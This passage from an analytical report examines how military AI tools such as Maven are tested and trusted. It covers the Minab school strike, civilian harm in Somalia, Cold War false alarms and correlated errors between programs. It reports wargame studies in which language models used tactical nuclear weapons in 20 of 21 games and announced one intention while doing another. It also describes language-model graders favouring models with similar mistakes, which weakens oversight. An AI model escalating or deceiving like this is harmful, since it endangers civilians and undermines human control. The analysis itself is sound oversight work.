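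It is disputed whether staff failed to check because they relied on Maven. The case that they did comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's account in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school's record went into Maven with the other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. The officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this.

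An officer who believes Maven flags outdated records may stop checking for them, even if nobody decided to drop the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one target record in ten is out of date. If Maven flagged 90 percent of outdated records and never flagged a sound one, only about 1 percent of unflagged records would be out of date, and the officer could reasonably spend the time elsewhere. If Maven does not check for outdated records, 10 percent of unflagged records would still be out of date. The officer sees the same screen in both cases. The missed events in the student experiment were similar, except that the students knew their aid was supposed to announce them.

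Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that staff often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Palantir's statement could therefore be true even if users relied too heavily on the software, expecting it to do something it was never built to do. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that someone saw the lack of such checks as a problem worth fixing.

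In March, before these officials spoke, the news site Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists over many years. The base in Minab was a fixed target that planners would have chosen in advance, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving ones. Reviewers would have looked at the base again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared new pictures with old ones. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search turned up the school. Officials who spoke to The New York Times that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

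These accounts are mostly about different questions. Semafor's sources explain how the wrong record was created and why it was never corrected. Nobody has produced evidence that software wrote it. Bloomberg's sources explain why the last people who could have caught the error did not. Staff can inherit a human mistake and then fail to check for it because of what they believe about a machine.

Where the accounts conflict, Bloomberg's sources probably had more information, because they had taken part in an inquiry that had barely begun when Semafor published. But they also had reasons to be selective, since officials whose department approved the strike may prefer to share the blame with a contractor's product. Former officers may likewise prefer to defend a programme they helped to build, and Palantir has software to sell. All the officials are anonymous, and it is unclear from the phrase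 "relied too much" how many people did so or what they would have checked otherwise.

The reports about alerts further complicate the claim of automation bias, because commanders who dismissed a database's warnings were not deferring to a machine. If both reports are right, senior officers disregarded existing alerts, while some of their staff were reassured by seeing no alerts in Maven, which was never said to provide them. Both could be true, since the warnings were in the databases and may not have reached everyone who used Maven. Both groups accepted whatever allowed the work to continue, so haste may explain their behavior as much as trust in software does.

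The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is another reason for caution about blaming AI. No AI was involved, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the building. George Tenet, the agency's director, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin. People can fail to check a target because they trust a colleague, an agency or a program. To blame Maven in particular, we would need to show that the staff checked less than they would have without it.

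According to The New Indian Express, investigators found that confidence in the military label was high at every stage of the process. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) refers to the school's presence on "lists of verified targets". The next reviewer could not tell from the high confidence or the word "verified" whether anyone had looked at a recent picture. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told reporters that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If so, some reviewers may have lacked the skill to catch the error even with more time.

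The inquiry that could settle much of this is unpublished. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and the command has held it since. CNN's sources also said that only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders still choosing targets might have learned from it. By early July nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual full review of the intelligence. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years. The findings were still secret on 23 October, when David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is probably right, and nobody has seriously claimed otherwise, but the information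 that person had when deciding is still unknown.

### What would decide the question

According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Neither a log of approvals nor a count of rejections can show whether reviewers catch errors, because reviewers who reject nothing may be careless, or the software may have made no mistakes during that period.

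For Minab, the most useful evidence would be a record of what each reviewer opened. If officers who used Maven opened recent pictures for fewer targets than officers who prepared similar targets without it under the same deadline, that would support what Bloomberg's sources said. If both groups rarely opened them, haste and bad records would be the better explanation. Interviews alone would be less convincing, because many pilots remembered a sign of fire that was never there.

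Measuring how often command staffs in general catch the system's errors requires planting some. An exercise could give two groups of trained officers the same targets, evidence and time limit, but give only one group the software's recommendations. The organisers would plant realistic errors, such as a school listed as a factory with a recent image one click away. If the unaided group caught 85 percent of them and the aided group caught 35 percent, automation bias would be the main problem, and a few dozen planted errors would be enough to show it. If the figures were 85 and 80 percent, the organisers would need about 900 planted errors per group to be reasonably sure of detecting any difference, and commanders could worry less about the software's influence and more about the 15 percent of errors that officers miss without it. If both groups caught very few, the cause would be the time limit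 or the evidence, and removing the software would not help.

The organisers should also count the correct targets that each group rejected, so that a staff can't score well by refusing everything. A commander needs a figure for a particular team before relying on it. Catching all 59 of 59 planted errors would support a claim that the team's *r* is at least 95 percent for errors of that kind and at that pace of work, by the same calculation as for error-free trials.

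## Do test results hold in war?

Software that does well in a trial may do badly in a campaign, and a team that catches every planted error in an exercise may still miss real ones in war. A common reason is distribution shift, which means that the conditions in use differ from those in the test. Almost all the good results for command software come from trials and exercises, while most of what the public knows about its performance in operations comes from journalists investigating particular failures. These two kinds of evidence are hard to compare because no armed force publishes a random sample of its software's wartime outputs.

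### The planning trial at Nellis

The best published result for the software comes from a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base. An AI system planned far faster than people did, and 97 percent of its plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of theirs. A headquarters under attack would want such a tool even if its advantage in war were half as large.

However, the vendor had already prepared the data. According to War on the Rocks, this included translating the narrative material as well as tidying spreadsheets. In a real headquarters, somebody has to do this work during the battle, and it can take longer than the planning. The trial also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show how the tool would perform over months of changing conditions.

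Clean data matters because a plan is viable only if the facts behind it are right. Suppose a plan depends on 20 database entries, such as an aircraft's fuel or a tanker's position, and fails if any of them is wrong. If each entry is right 99.5 percent of the time, all 20 are right about 90 percent of the time. If enemy jamming of the reports lowers each entry's accuracy to 95 percent, all 20 are right only about 36 percent of the time. The software could still rate 97 percent of its plans as viable, because it would be checking them against the same wrong entries.

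Human planners would receive the same bad data. They might cope better, because a planner who doubts an entry can call the tanker squadron, but the Nellis trial didn't test this. The Air Force could find out by giving human planners and the automated system the same unprepared data and scoring their plans against the true situation.

One operator at Nellis called the machine's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. These planners caught hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the options unworkable. The trial therefore supports giving the software to experienced planners, but not using it in a headquarters that has already reassigned them.

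### How well Maven recognised objects

Object recognition is easier to score than planning, because testers can check whether the object in a picture was a tank. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures for Maven. The software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy dropped below 30 percent in bad conditions such as snow.

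These figures are more than two years old, so developers have had time to retrain the models, which may now match or outperform the analysts. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published any newer figures. In 2026, a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. Nobody outside the programme can check that claim without an error rate.

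The old figures do show how little an average reveals about a particular campaign. Suppose a tenth of the test pictures showed snow, and the software got 30 percent of those right and 63 percent of the others. Its average score would be about 60 percent. In a winter campaign where four pictures in five showed snow, the same software would average about 37 percent. Analysts also see less in a snowstorm, so a fair comparison with the software would need their score in the same weather.

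New terrain caused similar trouble for the first generation of Maven's models. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, which probably gave them fewer examples of other landscapes.

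Even software that is right only 60 percent of the time can be useful for searching. Suppose one picture in 100 shows a launcher, an analyst can examine 100 pictures an hour, and the software can examine 10,000. In an hour, the analyst will find 0.84 launchers on average and the software will find 60. An analyst then has to separate those 60 from the false alarms, but that takes far less time than examining every picture.

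High detection accuracy doesn't prevent wrong strikes, because detecting a vehicle doesn't show who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has never released the results of a second review.

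If Barakat's account is true, a test of object recognition would still count the detection as a success, because the software found a vehicle that was on the road. Testers would record a failure only if they scored what the commander did with the detection.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, is the most direct public attempt to find out what happened after Maven entered use. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia during the two years before Maven arrived there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

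| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The other 19 deaths came from the increase in deaths per strike.

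That increase may be partly due to chance. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this wide would appear roughly a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike are even less stable, since one strike on a crowded place can kill more people than dozens of others combined.

Data on more strikes would reduce this uncertainty but would not solve the main problem, which is that the rules changed at about the same time. In early 2017 the Trump administration made parts of Somalia "an area of active hostilities". According to The Nation, Africa Command could then attack anyone it deemed a member of the armed group Al Shabaab, whereas before the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack, and officers lower in the chain of command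 could approve strikes. The administration also loosened the requirement that commanders be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The military also came to use private contractors more.

Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The new rules came about eight months before Maven, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Comparing those eight months with the months just after Maven arrived would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of Maven, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

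The comparison also cannot separate strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, because that information is classified. Suppose Maven contributed to 30 of the 153 later strikes and doubled the risk to civilians in those, from 14 to 28 percent. The share of all strikes that harmed civilians would rise only from 14 to about 17 percent, too small a change to distinguish from chance in a sample this size. If Maven had instead made those 30 strikes safer, that effect could also go undetected.

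Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reply to advocates who claim it did. But readers could take the headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, to mean that the software caused the deaths. The article itself acknowledges that other factors contributed and that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible".

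Maven may also have affected civilians by making more strikes possible. Its goals included finding more targets and speeding up the work. If it succeeded, some of the 89 additional strikes happened because of it. In that case, an assessment of the software should include the civilians those strikes killed, even if every identification was correct. An error rate per target would not measure this effect.

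### Gaps in the official records

Official casualty figures do little to fill the gaps in Airwars' data. In the first half of 2019, Africa Command tracked seven reports of American and allied attacks in Somalia that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020). It acknowledged no civilian casualties there for the whole year. The command may have had grounds for rejecting each report. But if its official count stays at zero whatever happens, the command can't use that count to tell whether new software has raised or lowered civilian casualties.

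Sometimes a command may not know where it used AI. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It adds that Central Command, when later asked about the use of AI, said it "did not know". Unless someone records which targets the software proposed, investigators can't calculate how often it was wrong.

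Individual errors can reveal faults that testers missed. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. This may be the aborted operation that three US senators raised in September 2026. The system had access to intercepted signals and open sources. Combining sources usually makes such software more useful, but it also creates errors that testers won't find by checking each source separately.

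### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't observe a language model advising a president in a real nuclear crisis, so they study models in imaginary ones. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), simulated a world of eight fictional countries. In each run, one model controlled all eight for 14 simulated days, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, so its behavior is a poor guide to that of products a headquarters would buy.

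Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had newer models play against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as rival leaders. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model could announce one intention and then do something else. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

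At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attack was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent, even when losing badly, though some temporarily reduced their violence.

The models also behaved differently when Payne changed the setting. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply when told of a deadline. Testers who had used only the open-ended games would have concluded it was a cautious adviser. Real crises often have deadlines, such as an ultimatum or the flight time of a missile, so a command staff could face this kind of distribution shift.

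In a 2024 study, Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues repeatedly put the same military crisis to five models, let them answer in their own words, and measured how consistent the answers were. Each model gave answers that differed in meaning. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could produce as much variation as the randomness that developers build into the models. Two officers with the same facts could therefore get different advice, and each might see only one answer.

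*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the design of an earlier wargame study with two changes that need no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially. This suggests that a high escalation rate is not a fixed property of language models. Testers also have to use the same settings and instructions as the headquarters, since a careless change could undo the improvement.

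Without a group of experts playing Payne's games under the same rules, it is unclear how much of the nuclear use came from the models and how much from the design of the games. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a different game, about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found considerable agreement overall but significant differences over particular actions.

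There are other reasons not to treat the 95 percent figure as a forecast. Payne's models played leaders, whereas a military model would normally advise people who could ignore it. Nobody would die if Payne's models chose badly, and they may have treated the crisis as a contest to win. Payne claims only that the conditions approximate the pressures of a nuclear crisis "within obvious ethical constraints". Human opponents might also react to the automation itself, which a game played only between models can't measure. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

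Simulations are better at revealing dangerous behaviour than at ruling it out. If a model uses nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 imaginary crises, a commander has good reason not to let it advise on them until someone can explain the result. If a model never used them in 21 games, the commander would have much weaker grounds for trusting it. By the bound used earlier for error-free trials, its true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 13 percent, and that bound applies only if real crises resemble the games.

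A headquarters could also compare its current model with a proposed replacement by testing both on the same simulated crises. It would have to do this often, because the Pentagon wants to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of release, and published studies usually take much longer.

### Whether the Pentagon is gathering the evidence

The Pentagon could answer many of these questions from its own operations if its projects recorded how their systems performed. The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 audit gives some reason to doubt that they all will, since three of the ten officials surveyed were unsure whether monitoring would continue after deployment. KJZZ reports that six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. It is good that those teams looked, but without monitoring they won't learn how often the risks lead to errors.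 The survey was small, so even if the auditors had chosen the projects at random, the share of all Pentagon AI projects with this uncertainty about monitoring could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

The audit's findings about the Pentagon's central oversight are clearer. Seven of the ten posts in the responsible AI division were vacant, and Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A council meant to share advice across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the division's staff had other priorities. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have helped with problems they faced in that period.

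The division mainly educates and coordinates, so its vacancies don't prove that projects are skipping tests. But if nobody collects results from different commands, each command may have to discover the same fault separately. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations to deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter. By 22 October it had done neither, and officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being restructured.

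### Data that would decide the question

The most useful data would link each test to later use. Before a system went into service, testers would record the error rate they expected under each set of conditions. Units would then take a random sample of its wartime outputs and check each one against evidence the software had not used.

Suppose testers predicted an error rate of 2 percent and investigators examined 300 outputs from the war. If the prediction was right, the investigators would expect about six errors and would find 11 or more less than one time in twenty. If the true rate in war was 5 percent, they would find at least 11 almost nine times in ten. A few hundred careful investigations could therefore show that the error rate was much higher in war than in testing, even in a campaign with thousands of targets.

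To find out whether the software makes strikes safer, investigators also need to compare strikes made with and without it under the same rules. The Pentagon could introduce a new system in some units before others, choosing the units at random, and compare their results over the same months. For past strikes, it could search its classified records to find out which targets the software proposed, which version was in use, and what rules applied at the time.

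Investigators would need nearly 700 strikes with the software and nearly 700 without it to have a good chance of detecting a rise from one in seven to one in five in the share of strikes that harm civilians. The Somalia study had 217 strikes in total. The Iran campaign had about 13,000 targets, but if almost all of them passed through Maven, there may be no suitable comparison group. Comparing launchers that the software found with bunkers that planners chose years earlier would confuse the effect of the software with that of the type of target.

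Congress already requires the Pentagon to review civilian harm. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes one such review, in which the Pentagon accepted responsibility for those deaths in Yemen in 2025. Congress could also require the Pentagon to state in the review whether software proposed each target. The review would still miss unreported harm, and it would need similar information about strikes that harmed no civilians.

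An armed force can and should count the false alarms its nuclear attack warning software raises in peacetime, but it can't measure how often the software would miss a real attack because it has no real attacks to test it on.

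## Are second sources independent, and is there time to use them?

Nuclear early warning has a long record of false alarms. In 1960, a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. The American system guards against such errors by using two physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile itself, so something that causes a false reading in one will often not affect the other.

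Staff need this cross-check often. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, counted 3,703 routine conferences between command posts in the 18 months to June 1980, or nearly seven a day. Another 147 conferences concerned possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

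### A training scenario, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive gives the total as 1,400 missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a declassified memorandum attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Data from a simulated attack, meant to resemble a real one, had entered the live system. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell from the display that the attack was false.

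The sensor data showed that the alarm was false. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on the display. Some of this data also went directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers there noticed the discrepancy within 60 seconds, and a threat assessment conference rejected the alarm in under six minutes. According to an Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that there was no attack.

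Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable on this point because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the records, though he had reason to reassure Carter.

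Engineers never fully explained the failure. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how the test data had reached the live display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. It got a separate test facility after the alarm, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

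### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to test the lines. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the rest of the night from declassified papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). SAC's screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that "had already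 impacted".

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts saw different numbers. The faulty chip handled messages that NORAD sent out after analysing the sensor data, so it could not affect the sensors or their direct feeds to the other posts.

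This second source was incomplete, however. SAC and the Pentagon received direct data only from the satellites and the newer radars that detected submarine-launched missiles. The radars that tracked land-based missiles sent data only to NORAD. NORAD's staff had no display of what their own computer was sending out, so they could say they saw no attack but could not explain why SAC saw one.

Rejecting the alarm did not immediately end the alert. About three minutes after the first false reading, NORAD reported that all was clear. But 21 minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off as a result. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say the conference was meant to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and thinks the officers followed their checklists even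 though they had good evidence that the alarm was false.

The false warnings returned three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, and SAC started its bombers' engines again. NORAD formally rejected the alarm after three and a half minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. The fault had probably also appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and staff dismissed the reading without a conference.

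NORAD then changed the filler message and added a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting crews. These changes were sensible, but GAO reported in 1985 that the false events had not stopped.

### Petrov's judgment, September 1983

The evidence about the best-known Soviet alarm is much weaker. Podvig (2025) notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that almost no documents on Soviet incidents are available, so most details come from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

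On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported several missiles launched from the United States, five in most accounts. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation, found none, and reported a false alarm. The usual explanation is that a satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

The visual check gave Petrov some evidence, but the images appear to have come from the same satellite system, so, unlike radar, they were not an independent source. Soviet radars could not yet have detected missiles launched from the United States, so the lack of a radar detection meant little at first. In later interviews Petrov said he had decided within minutes, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. He also said he had not been certain.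 Only the continued absence of missiles on radar, and then of explosions, settled the question.

Petrov's reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed the kind of mass attack that he thought would begin a real war. It could also fail if an enemy tried to kill the leadership with a few missiles. The sensor check used in 1979 did not depend on guessing the enemy's plan.

Petrov's decision may not have been the only thing that prevented a war. According to Podvig, Soviet procedure allowed leaders who received a valid alarm to issue a preliminary command that made a launch order possible. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov still kept a false warning from reaching frightened leaders at a very tense time, but the procedure would have given them another chance to discover the mistake.

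### Minutes left for a decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, so a check lasting three to eight minutes leaves some time to decide. A missile from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), one of three radars on the American West Coast reported "with high confidence" on 3 October 1979 that such a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that William Odom, a White House military aide who was on the conference call about the warning, told his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the experience had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

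Sometimes faster analysis cannot help, because the necessary evidence does not exist yet. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands during an exercise, and one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The radars had correctly detected missiles, but the officers had to watch them fly further to learn where they were going.

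In his memoir, Robert Gates, later defense secretary, describes how Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time and said other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so the one-minute margin may not be reliable.

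Podvig asks what would have happened in June 1980 if SAC's screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of simple numbers. A call to NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the software had reached its assessment. If software combines the data from every sensor into one assessment, designers might also be tempted to remove the direct feeds that allowed officers to reject the American alarms. Designers could instead keep the unprocessed sensor data on a separate screen, though officers would still need enough training to read it.

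### Learning only from alarms that ended safely

Brown concluded in 1979 that the system had worked because people had corrected the machine's mistake. That is a fair description, but it doesn't establish that people will correct the next one. If we count the four threat assessment conferences and the Soviet alarm as five similar trials, the earlier formula for error-free records gives an upper bound of 45 percent on the chance that such an alarm ends in war. The real risk may be tiny, but five alarms are too few to show that. The record is also skewed toward safe endings, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

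The alarms also happened under favourable conditions. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's warning that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The records are also incomplete, because before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by equipment failures, which it thought happened two or three times a year.

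None of these cases shows how staff would treat a true warning. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether staff could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. Each false alarm that officers correctly reject may make them more likely to reject a true warning.

### Programs that fail together

Officers could reject the American alarms relatively easily because the faults were outside the sensors they used as a check. Common-cause failure is harder to detect when two programs do the same job, because the teams that wrote them may make mistakes on the same difficult cases, even if they worked separately and shared no code.

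In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without working together. Each program performed a simplified missile defence task, reading radar data and deciding whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

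Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, when independent errors would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together. The published counts also allow a calculation of what an average user of these programs could expect:

| Wrong programs | Actual rate per million tests | Rate if errors were independent |
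|---|---|---|
| One program used alone | 702 | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two programs out of three | 37 | 1.1 |

A majority vote among three programs was about 19 times as reliable as one program, but it would have been more than 600 times as reliable if the programs had failed independently. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test about 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.07 percent overall. The second program was still a useful check, because it was right in 98 percent of the cases where the first was wrong, but it was a much weaker check than multiplying the error rates would suggest.

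Later analysis found that some inputs were harder than others, so programs with different mistakes could still fail on the same test. Critics objected that the programmers were students and the problem was small. Professional teams might do better, but an armed force would need evidence before assuming that.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models have more in common than those programs did, because developers train them on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, which used four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time.

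Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

Suppose that when one model misreads an intelligence report, a second model also misreads it 40 percent of the time. If their wrong readings match in 60 percent of those cases, the second model will confirm 24 percent of the first one's mistakes. If they matched in only 33 percent, it would confirm about 13 percent.

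These results come mostly from exam questions, not intelligence work. Some wrong answers tempt people as well as models, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answered correctly can appear to share an error. The study also predates the strongest current models. For these reasons, the 60 percent figure should not be applied directly to a targeting system.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used as graders gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. A language model asked to review a target summary may therefore be least critical of a summary written by a model like itself.

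### Rechecking targets after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on the school in Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Central Command also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The Hindustan Times, also relaying Bloomberg's report, quotes a source who said the new tools check for factors that disqualify a target and for mistakes that "human review may have missed".

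There is a good case for these tools because software can compare far more entries with public sources than staff can, which might have exposed the outdated record in Minab. A tool that also searched the analyst's unlinked note from 2019 would have had another chance to find the error. An analyst can check a warning by opening the note or picture, so the tool's findings can be useful even if they are not independent. Knight and Leveson's experiment also suggests that a second program can catch most of the first one's mistakes even when their errors are correlated.

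It is dangerous to treat the absence of a warning from the tool as confirmation, because the tool may rely on the same outdated entry as the first system and find nothing inconsistent. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an error found in one review may return in the next unless someone fixes the original record. Public accounts do not identify which models the new checks use, or whether the same models also summarise the intelligence. If the same models do both, the check may repeat the original misreading.

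For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Ten of the errors are visible in open sources, and the other ten appear in none of the data the tool reads. If the tool finds nine of the visible errors and none of the others, 11 wrong targets remain. A test using only visible errors would show a 90 percent detection rate, and a commander who applied that rate to all 20 errors would expect only two to remain. The tool would have prevented nine wrong strikes, but it would also have given the commander a reason to accept the remaining targets with too little checking.

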